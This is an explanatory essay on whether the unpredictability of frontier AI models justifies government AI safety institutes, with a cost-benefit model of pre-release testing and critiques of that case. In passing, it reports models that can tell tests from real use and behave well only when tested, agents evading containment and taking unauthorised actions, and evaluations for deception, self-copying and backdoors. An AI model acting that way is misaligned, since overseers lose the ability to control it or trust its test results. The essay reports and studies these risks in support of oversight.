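# The unpredictability of frontier AI models as a reason for government AI safety institutes

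## What AI safety institutes are and what is meant by unpredictable AI

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and carries out or funds research on their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The institute was first housed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" as AI advances quickly and in unforeseen ways. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the minister who ran DSIT, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", in which people were surprised by a technology of their own making.

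Preventing surprises is an odd goal for a safety body. A road-safety agency can count deaths, but it is much less clear how anyone would measure surprises that did not happen.

DSIT gave the institute three functions. It would run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can get it to do. It would do foundational AI safety research, focusing on questions that companies and universities were neglecting. It would also exchange information voluntarily with other governments, developers, academics and the public, partly because competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what rival developers can tell one another.

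The early evaluations were to cover four areas. Testers would look for "dual-use" abilities, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and for effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs. They would attack developers' safeguards on their models. They would also look for abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators and self-copying. DSIT warned that these abilities "may emerge unexpectedly".

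*Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported evaluations of 16 models in twelve months. The institute used automated sets of questions to gauge a model's abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat then probed the model at length, which testers call red-teaming. In "uplift" studies, which resemble randomised trials, the institute measured whether novices or students did better at a potentially harmful task with a model's help. Such work is called pre-deployment testing when it takes place before a developer releases the model to the public.

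According to DSIT, the institute is not a regulator, its evaluations do not designate any system as "safe", and companies remain responsible for release decisions. Under DSIT's definition, an evaluation adds to what governments and companies know and may serve as an early warning, but it is not a pass-or-fail test. Ilott and Leung likewise wrote that the tests are not "government safety certificates". The institute also depended on the developers' goodwill from the start, because its access to unreleased models rested on a pledge by leading companies.

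Other governments copied much of this design. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does some of the same testing, but it also regulates.

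### The bodies and their changes of name

- April 2023: the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September.
- November 2023: the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In the same month the United States announced a US AI Safety Institute, which sits in the Commerce Department.
- November 2024: nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
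- 14 February 2025: the UK institute became the AI Security Institute, a name that the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), said better reflected its focus on risks with security implications.
- 3 June 2025: the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.
- December 2025: the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.
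- July 2026: the UK government broke up DSIT and announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).
- Autumn 2026: the US centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" on 29 September, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October.

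The institutes' stated purposes also changed. In Britain, the word "surprise" was dropped from the mission before the institute was renamed. By the first anniversary, Ilott and Leung gave the mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding" of the safety of advanced AI, and the AI Security Institute has a very similar mission today. The underlying worry remained, however. Ten days after the renaming, in a statement that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that nobody yet knew their full extent. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the minister for AI, Narayan (2026) said the institute's experts were there to understand these systems "and how they behave".

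The American centre's national-security evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to its page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. These are risks that somebody can already show, so this focus differs from a mission to prevent surprise.

### Why developers discover a model's abilities after training

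A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Such a model can surprise the people who built it because nobody writes its rules line by line, as a programmer does for ordinary software such as a tax calculator. A colleague can read the calculator's code and work out what it will do with a given income.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, explains that developers instead begin with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text, images or audio through the network. With text, the network usually predicts the next word. When the prediction is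 wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. This process repeats for billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Patterns form in the network as a result. In an image model, the early layers might come to respond to edges and simple shapes and the deeper layers to faces, although no engineer defined a face. Abilities form the same way. The developer picks the data, the size of the network and the exercise, and abilities that help with the exercise tend to develop.

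The second stage, post-training, is more deliberate. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward the outputs that human raters prefer, or (in mathematics and programming) reward answers that a computer can check. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Developers therefore do specify some things about a frontier model in advance. A company that wants a model to program better can reward good programs, and this generally works. But a company can set only a limited number of targets for a model with a vast number of possible uses, and training for one target can also enable uses the company doesn't want. As Bengio and colleagues point out, systems that write functional code also help people create malware.

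Developers can determine a model's abilities from its finished weights only to a limited degree, because the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. They therefore have to test the model to find out what it can do. Computer Weekly quoted the report's conclusion that how models acquire capabilities and behave is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

The same trained model can also have quite different abilities depending on the software that someone later builds around it. Developers connect models to web browsers, memory and other tools. A model that uses such tools to take many steps towards a goal, without a person directing each step, is called an agent.

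### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call AI unpredictable may be talking about the abilities of future models, unnoticed abilities of existing models, or what a familiar model will do next. Evidence about one of these is often no evidence about the others. For example, better forecasts of the next model's test scores would not help a bank that wants to know whether today's model will follow an instruction every time.

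Unpredictable capability means uncertainty about what a future model will be able to do. When ChatGPT appeared, general-purpose systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, or write working software from a simple request. Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading systems could do both about three years later. Someone in 2022 might well have expected progress but had little idea which of these abilities would come first, or when. Bengio and colleagues were no more definite about progress to 2030, which they said might stall, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

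Unpredictability is a safety problem because an ability may arrive before anyone has prepared for it. Fixing vulnerable software and passing laws take time, but a developer can release a model in a day. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public unprotected. Unpredictability also creates a more mundane problem for reliability. Abilities are "jagged", meaning that a system may do well at a difficult task and fail at one that looks simpler. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a general expectation of progress whether the next model will handle the hospital's own tasks.

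A hidden capability is an ability that an existing model has but that testers have not yet brought out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and it may involve better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. Computing time alone can make a large difference. Bengio and colleagues report substantial gains in mathematics, software engineering and science when models generate intermediate steps before answering. They illustrate this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system that answered without intermediate steps proposed a sugar cube and justified it line by line, while another that first worked through several candidates got the right answer. These were two different systems, so the comparison is only an illustration, but a single model can also do better for a user who allows it more computing time than the testers did.

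DSIT's research plans in 2023 included work on an "evaluation-capability gap", by which it meant that evaluators underestimate what a system can do. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the international network's first guidance for outside evaluators, which also addresses this problem by recommending ways to keep improving elicitation during a test.

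If testers miss a dangerous ability, the developer will choose safeguards suited to a weaker model than the one it is releasing. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models could give such help, but ruling it out is harder than demonstrating it because there is always another prompt or tool to try. A mistake is especially serious with an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, because the developer cannot recall it when the ability is discovered.

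For someone who wants a dependable tool, the error that matters is often that tests overstate, rather than understate, what a model will do. An ability that appears only after weeks of expert elicitation is of little use to a customer who types one plain question. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap", which is similar to DSIT's phrase but broader: performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, and it often overstates usefulness. Both kinds of error can affect the same model, whose maximum ability matters to an evaluator looking for danger and whose ordinary performance matters to a buyer.

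An existing model's behaviour is unpredictable when people cannot be sure what it will do in a given case, even if they know its abilities. In the simplest example from the report by Bengio and colleagues, systems sometimes give inconsistent outputs to identical inputs, so a user may ask the same question twice in the same words and get a correct answer, then a false one. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. This is a harder problem for an institute that relies mainly on tests, because a model that behaves well during an evaluation may not do so in real use.

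Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits that people have given it. It is distinct from capability, so a highly capable model can be badly aligned. The governments at the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park nevertheless linked the two. In their declaration, which Araujo and colleagues quote, they named misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of serious risk, and attributed both partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

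The safety risk of an odd output depends on what the model is connected to. A person can read a chatbot's bad answer and discard it, but an agent may already have sent the message or deleted the file. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier because people have fewer chances to intervene before a failure causes harm. Medicine illustrates the problem of reliability. On the evidence available at the end of 2025, AI systems could diagnose more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings but lacked the consistency that clinical use requires. High average accuracy is of limited use to a doctor who cannot tell which patients the system will misdiagnose.

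Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Developers use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know particularly little about these models. An ability that a developer's staff already know about can therefore surprise a government.

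## The case that unpredictable models call for a public evaluator

Disclosure can inform officials of abilities that a developer's staff already know about. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their power to restrain advanced AI, recommends that governments protect whistleblowers and require developers to report their models' abilities and any incidents. Otherwise, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. But a company can report only what it has found, and officials still have to decide whether to believe the report.

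The case for a public evaluator starts from those two limits. It has four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone planning or noticing them.
2. Much of the cost of being surprised falls on the public.
3. Developers' own tests follow no common standard, and outsiders cannot check the results.
4. Some tests need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

Supporters conclude that the state should test frontier models for itself.

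DSIT makes most of this argument in a few sentences of the UK institute's founding paper, but the idea is older than ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) urged governments to build their own infrastructure for measuring what AI systems can do. The aim was to provide a steady supply of data rather than to judge any one model. If officials learned, for example, that offensive uses of AI in computer security were developing much faster than defensive ones, they could try to correct the balance.

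### How a dangerous ability goes unnoticed

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called this the "unexpected capabilities problem". Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some people in the industry shared the concern. Jade Leung, one of the six lead authors, was then at OpenAI and later became the UK institute's chief technology officer.

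A model's overall performance, meaning roughly how often it errs on its training exercise, tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but a particular ability can improve quite suddenly. Examples include unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face, where 10 plus 5 makes 3). A developer might therefore forecast overall performance very well and still not foresee the one ability that matters.

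Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged, but the premise doesn't depend on them. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all, and even an ability that grew gradually will surprise people if nobody looked for it. Abilities also grow after release, as customers find better prompts and tools. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available. Failures turn up late too. Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, one user found a string of characters that made it malfunction.

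If this is right, a single test just before release is not enough. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a model's abilities emerges.

Governments accepted early that frontier AI models are unpredictable. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which preceded the Bletchley Park summit, warned that current abilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union then backed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which states that nobody fully understands such abilities and that they are "therefore hard to predict".

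The "therefore" in that sentence is open to question. People drew up usable tide tables centuries before anyone could explain the tides, and developers can predict the smooth improvement in overall performance without understanding it. Poor understanding makes prediction harder, but how much harder is an empirical question. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose contributors include many Chinese companies and research bodies, refers in its definition of frontier AI to major risks that are "difficult to fully anticipate or constrain in advance". This shows how widely people now accept the premise, but it isn't evidence that the premise is true.

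An unnoticed ability is more dangerous when a model is hard to control and easy to copy. Developers design safeguards for the dangers they know about, so an unknown ability may have no safeguard. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. If testers had then discovered a dangerous ability, Meta could not have recalled the copies.

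### Who pays for a surprise

The Bletchley signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This describes how bad a surprise could be, but the case for a public evaluator also depends on who would suffer the harm.

Bengio and colleagues argue that many harms from AI fall on third parties, who neither built the system nor chose to use it. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of another person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Economists call this a market failure, because the product costs society more than it costs to develop. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

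Courts could in principle make the company pay for the harm its model causes. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law can do this, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because the developer shares responsibility with whoever built the application and whoever used it. Developers still have a real reason to test, since they would bear some of the losses from a disaster through lawsuits and damaged reputations. The case for a public evaluator assumes only that this reason is weaker than the public's.

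This would justify a number of policies, including stricter liability or compulsory insurance. It doesn't yet explain why civil servants should be testing models.

### What outsiders can check

In 2023 DSIT complained that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the leading companies, with "no common standard in quality or consistency" and no way for governments to verify the results. Companies have since become more forthcoming, and in 2025 twelve of them published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. But Bengio and colleagues found that most such efforts were still voluntary, and that nobody had an established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a remaining risk was acceptable.

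In many sciences a rival laboratory can repeat a doubtful experiment, but repeating the development of a leading AI system would cost too much, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues calculate that the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate of about 3.5 times a year. Developers also disclose only part of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during training and the model's results on internal tests. They have some good reasons for this, such as security and intellectual property.

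Governments face an "evidence dilemma" in which they must either act on thin evidence or wait while the risk grows. Some of the missing evidence doesn't exist yet because the science of testing is immature, and some is in companies' files. A public evaluator with access to the model can start obtaining the evidence companies hold right away, but the science will take years to mature, whoever does the research. Bengio and colleagues describe the problem but make no policy recommendations, so it is the argument's supporters who conclude that a public evaluator is needed.

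An outside evaluator can also choose which risks to test for. The UK AISI says one benefit of independence is that a third party has no conflict of interest in making that choice. A company could run every test honestly and still leave out one that might produce awkward results.

An independent evaluator may still keep much of its work private. In describing its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute said that it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the results, and that it aims to publish only a selection of its findings. The White House has gone further. In August 2026 it announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but is not releasing it publicly, according to *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

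This secrecy is sensible, because a test is not much use if its questions are known beforehand. But a citizen can't check a confidential government test any more easily than a confidential company test, so the public is being asked to trust the government instead of the company. The government may well deserve more trust, since it does not profit from the model's release. Still, Araujo and colleagues report that critics think the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

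### Knowledge that only governments hold

None of the premises so far requires the evaluator to be a government. A university or a non-profit could be independent of the developers, and a law could give it access to their models. But DSIT held that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because these need "very sensitive knowledge". *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), likewise notes that the institutes have access to national security information that developers lack.

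Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and the model gives a fluent, forty-step answer. To judge the answer, the tester has to know which steps people usually fail at, and a government that knows this has strong reasons not to publish it. The test can also be hazardous. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluating some abilities may mean prompting a model to carry out dangerous tasks, including some involved in weapons development.

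This premise covers only weapons and some kinds of cyberattack, though, and has little bearing on whether a model manipulates its users or gives unreliable medical advice. Governments also routinely share secrets with vetted defence contractors. So the premise shows that the state must be involved in certain tests, but not that it must run an institute to test frontier models in general.

### Why not leave it to private auditors?

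In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes that governments use for other risky industries, mainly in the United States, covering products such as aircraft, medical software and radio equipment. For each regime, they asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

Public bodies did more of this work where the information was sensitive, where a company's claims were expensive to verify, where the risks were uncertain, and where outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved at every stage. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies judged only the auditors.

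Frontier AI looks more like aviation on these criteria. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially tests that let testers examine some or all of a model's internal workings. They thought publicly supervised private firms might be more efficient at auditing a company's management and security, and at running "black-box" tests, in which the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs. They roughly estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for auditing.

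The comparison shows what governments do, but Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the regimes work. They assumed that an auditing regime works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry. Their evidence makes a public evaluator for frontier AI look normal, but it can't be used to estimate how many accidents such a body would prevent.

Not everyone who accepts the premises reaches the same conclusion. Anderljung and colleagues wanted more than an evaluator: safety standards, reporting requirements, and possibly an authority with enforcement powers. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and they warned that premature rules could lock in the wrong practices and burden safety research. The signatories of the declaration that the UK government published were less specific. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing,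 on developers. Their agenda included risk-based policies in each country, testing tools, scientific research and "relevant public sector capability", but prescribed neither a public evaluator nor licences.

A public evaluator without regulatory powers is a compromise between these positions. It is easier to defend than a licensing system while so much is unknown, because testing adds information without setting a rule. However, the evaluator may find something alarming and have no power to stop the release.

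The premises support having at least one competent public evaluator, perhaps several that share results, but not many weak ones. CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluations if every government develops its own standards. Many governments are also not ready to evaluate models. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

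### What one test is worth

A simple calculation helps to show what the argument depends on. The numbers below are illustrative: they are not estimates of any real model's risk. Let V be the value to society of testing one model before release:

V = p·s·H − [p·s + (1 − p)·f]·D − C

Here p is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability, s is the detection rate (the chance that the test finds the ability if it is there), and H is the harm that finding it prevents. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that the test raises an alarm about a harmless model. D is the cost of the delay that follows an alarm, and C is the cost of the test.

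Suppose p = 5%, s = 70%, H = £10 billion, f = 10%, D = £50 million and C = £5 million. The chance that the model is dangerous and the test catches it is 5% × 70%, or 3.5%, so the expected benefit is £350 million. The test also raises a false alarm 9.5% of the time (95% × 10%), which brings the total chance of an alarm to 13% and the expected cost of delay to £6.5 million. After subtracting that and the £5 million for the test, V is about £338 million. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false, but the test is still well worth its cost because a delay costs so much less than the harm.

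If p is 0.01% and everything else stays the same, the expected benefit falls to £0.7 million. False alarms and the test itself still cost about £10 million, so V is about −£9 million. The test breaks even when p is roughly 0.14%, or one model in 700.

Because frontier models are unpredictable, nobody knows p for the next one. With these numbers, a pointless test wastes about £10 million, but a useful one can be worth hundreds of millions. Someone who saw a 97% chance that p was 0.01% and a 3% chance that it was 5% should still pay for the test. A critic can fairly reply that this result depends mostly on setting H at £10 billion, and that anyone can justify almost any test by choosing a large enough H.

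The formula also shows why a developer might decline a test that the public would want. If the company would bear only 1% of the harm but the whole cost of the delay and the test, its expected benefit from testing is £3.5 million against costs of £11.5 million. It would therefore lose £8 million by testing, while society as a whole would gain £338 million.

The formula may understate the cost of delay. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow an assessment of the model's abilities. The general release followed on 9 July. In that case the restriction began with the assessment, without waiting for an alarm. If every test delayed a release at a cost of £50 million, the break-even p would rise to about 0.8%, or one model in 130.

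People who think that unpredictability is overstated, or the wrong reason for public testing, can argue that p is small or that society can reduce H by other means. Anderljung and colleagues themselves favoured some of those means, such as having companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. If p is 5%, such measures would have to cut H from £10 billion to about £330 million before the test stopped being worthwhile. If p is 0.5%, cutting it to £2.9 billion is enough. The two objections are therefore much stronger in combination.

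Others dispute s because they think models are unpredictable in ways that tests can't detect. Testing can be worthwhile even with a low detection rate. With p at 5%, V stays positive until s falls to about 2%. But the formula assumes that missing a dangerous ability leaves everyone no worse off than not testing, which may be false because people may relax their safeguards after a clean result. If s is 10%, V is £40 million, and the test misses a dangerous ability 4.5% of the time. If false reassurance added about £900 million to the harm in each of those cases, it would cancel out the test's value.

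The value of a public test also depends on whether someone else already runs it. If the developer finds and fixes nine out of ten dangerous abilities, p for the public evaluator is about 0.5%, and V drops to about £25 million. That holds only if the public evaluator is as good at finding what the developer missed as it is at finding anything else, and testers who use the same prompts and tools will tend to miss the same things. If the public evaluator catches only one in ten of the abilities the developer missed, V is −£5 million. To get value from its tests, a government should therefore spend its money on those that the developer could not have run or would not have thought of running.

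## The case that unpredictability is overstated or the wrong reason

Two prominent critics of special treatment for AI would object that the calculation of what a test is worth relies on a probability, p, that nobody can soundly estimate. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can price a car policy by counting past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record or precise model, so they offer personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

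This criticism is fair, because with the numbers used earlier, a test breaks even if about one model in 700 is dangerous, and estimates that differ a hundredfold can easily fall on both sides of that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. A test that only produces information meets that standard fairly easily, but one that delays a release may not.

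### Harm depends on how people use a model

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025. They argue that several steps separate a new ability from its effect on society. Someone has to invent a method, someone else has to build a product with it, and then people and companies have to change how they work. The invention can be sudden, but the later steps usually take decades. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around it.

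The essay offers similar evidence for AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

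One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool had partly been "predicting" what a doctor already knew. Use in hospitals revealed a fault that testing before release had missed.

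Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that testers can find harm by examining a model alone. A criminal who wants to defraud a company might ask a model for a persuasive email to an employee, but a marketing department might make the same request. The email is harmful because of the criminal's plan, which the model has no access to. The better defences therefore come later, in email filters, browser protections and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of materials and orders for synthetic DNA.

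None of this requires AI to be predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable" at the head of a section. They think technical abilities are easier to foresee than social effects. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a description of AI in 2026 that proved, in their words, "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. The harm that some people suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while a widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived. (Some apparent jumps in ability are also artefacts of how researchers score tests, but their argument doesn't depend on this.)

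Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same uncertainty as the UK institute's founders but favor a different policy. Because risks are hard to establish before deployment, they consider approaches that try to assess or prevent them in advance "poorly suited" to AI. They prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm from any source and recover from it.

The writer Derek Thompson replied that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities are emergent and unknown even to developers, which he said could justify stopping companies from selling some products. In their answer, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which happens slowly. Slow adoption may therefore protect jobs without protecting hospitals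 from hackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan rely on defenders keeping up with attackers to limit misuse. For years, automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Although anyone can download these tools, they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such transitions can be painful. Early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

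Recent events also challenge the claim that risks arise when AI is deployed. Moody (2026) recounts in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that, by September 2026, agents had evaded containment and taken unauthorised actions in three major incidents, at least one of them during a safety evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running an agent with tools is already a kind of deployment. But deployment then begins inside the developer's or tester's own systems, before any customer has adopted the agent, and most of the social defences they describe come too late to prevent the first error.

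Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, but it may not matter much to the case for an institute, because resilience also requires information. A power company can't prepare for a new kind of attack until someone knows that models can carry it out.

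Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They want early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, reporting of harmful incidents, and research on how criminals actually use AI, where they find "a striking dearth of knowledge". A public institute could do all of this. Their 2026 essay judges government interventions by whether they restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass normal democratic processes. They see little of this in voluntary pre-deployment evaluations, which they say could give defenders more time if done well.

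They estimate that time at a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the leading ones. They therefore favour spending on defences rather than on restricting models. A few months could still help a hospital that needs to repair its software. So they disagree with supporters of public testing more about what should happen after an alarming result than about whether anyone should run the test.

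### Crime and national security as reason enough

A government can also justify testing models without claiming that they are unpredictable. Criminals commit fraud, hostile states attack computer networks, and both will use whatever tools help them. Officials therefore need to know how much help a given model provides, as they would with any other tool useful to an attacker.

British ministers moved towards this justification when they renamed the UK institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) listed the risks the new name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office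 and study problems such as how to stop abusers from making sexual images of children. Ministers also had an economic motive, as they expected a stronger institute to raise public confidence in AI and so encourage businesses to adopt it.

In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He also pointed to "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security. This is almost the opposite of an argument from unpredictability, because officials can plan for a steady trend.

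The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with those matters elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its own work on AI assurance, which covers ways of checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the founding plan, which included testing for biased outputs, unless the institute had done little about bias in practice. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. The critic agreed that national security was an essential duty, but warned that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms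 to people and society unaddressed.

The security view has an advantage over the argument from unpredictability because it would still hold if forecasting became much better. Even if researchers could predict exactly how well next year's model would write code, a government would still want to know whether a criminal could get past the developer's safeguards.

The security view still depends on uncertainty, because it assumes that models may have hidden capabilities and that nobody knows how strong their safeguards are. A test is worth running only when its result is in doubt. If officials already knew how much a model would help a fraudster, they could go straight to the response. But the security view doesn't require any claim that future models will be surprising or that existing ones behave erratically.

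The drawback of dropping those claims is that testers who work from a list of known threats may never look for an unlisted one. Kyle partly conceded this when he warned about risks from the models themselves. A model can exceed its limits while carrying out an honest user's request, with no criminal or hostile state involved. An institute that held strictly to the security view would have little reason to look for such behaviour, though the UK institute has not been that strict.

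On this view an institute would still do a lot of testing. It would measure how much models help with weapons, hacking and crime, try to break developers' safeguards, and pass the results to the agencies that deal with each threat. Kyle also instructed the UK institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". That follows from the same reasoning, since a fraudster doesn't have to use a British or American model.

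### Burdens on innovation and favours to incumbents

In June 2025 the American government gave a more hostile account of what safety institutes had been for. In the Department of Commerce statement that renamed the US centre, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

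Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, found the language somewhat contradictory, because the same statement said the centre would ensure that AI systems remained secure to national security standards. In addition, the original institute had no regulatory powers, so it could not have limited anyone itself.

A better version of the complaint is that governments can pressure developers into tests the law doesn't require. A developer that refuses a voluntary government test may look like it has something to hide, and one that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. In 2026, OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which shows that a body without formal powers can be involved in a real delay. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what the assessment found, but critics are right to count it as a drawback.

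The Commerce Department nevertheless kept the testing. It made the centre industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. It also added work on foreign models, including searches for backdoors (hidden means of access or control) and other covert behaviour. The centre was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick described the centre as a place where people would "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

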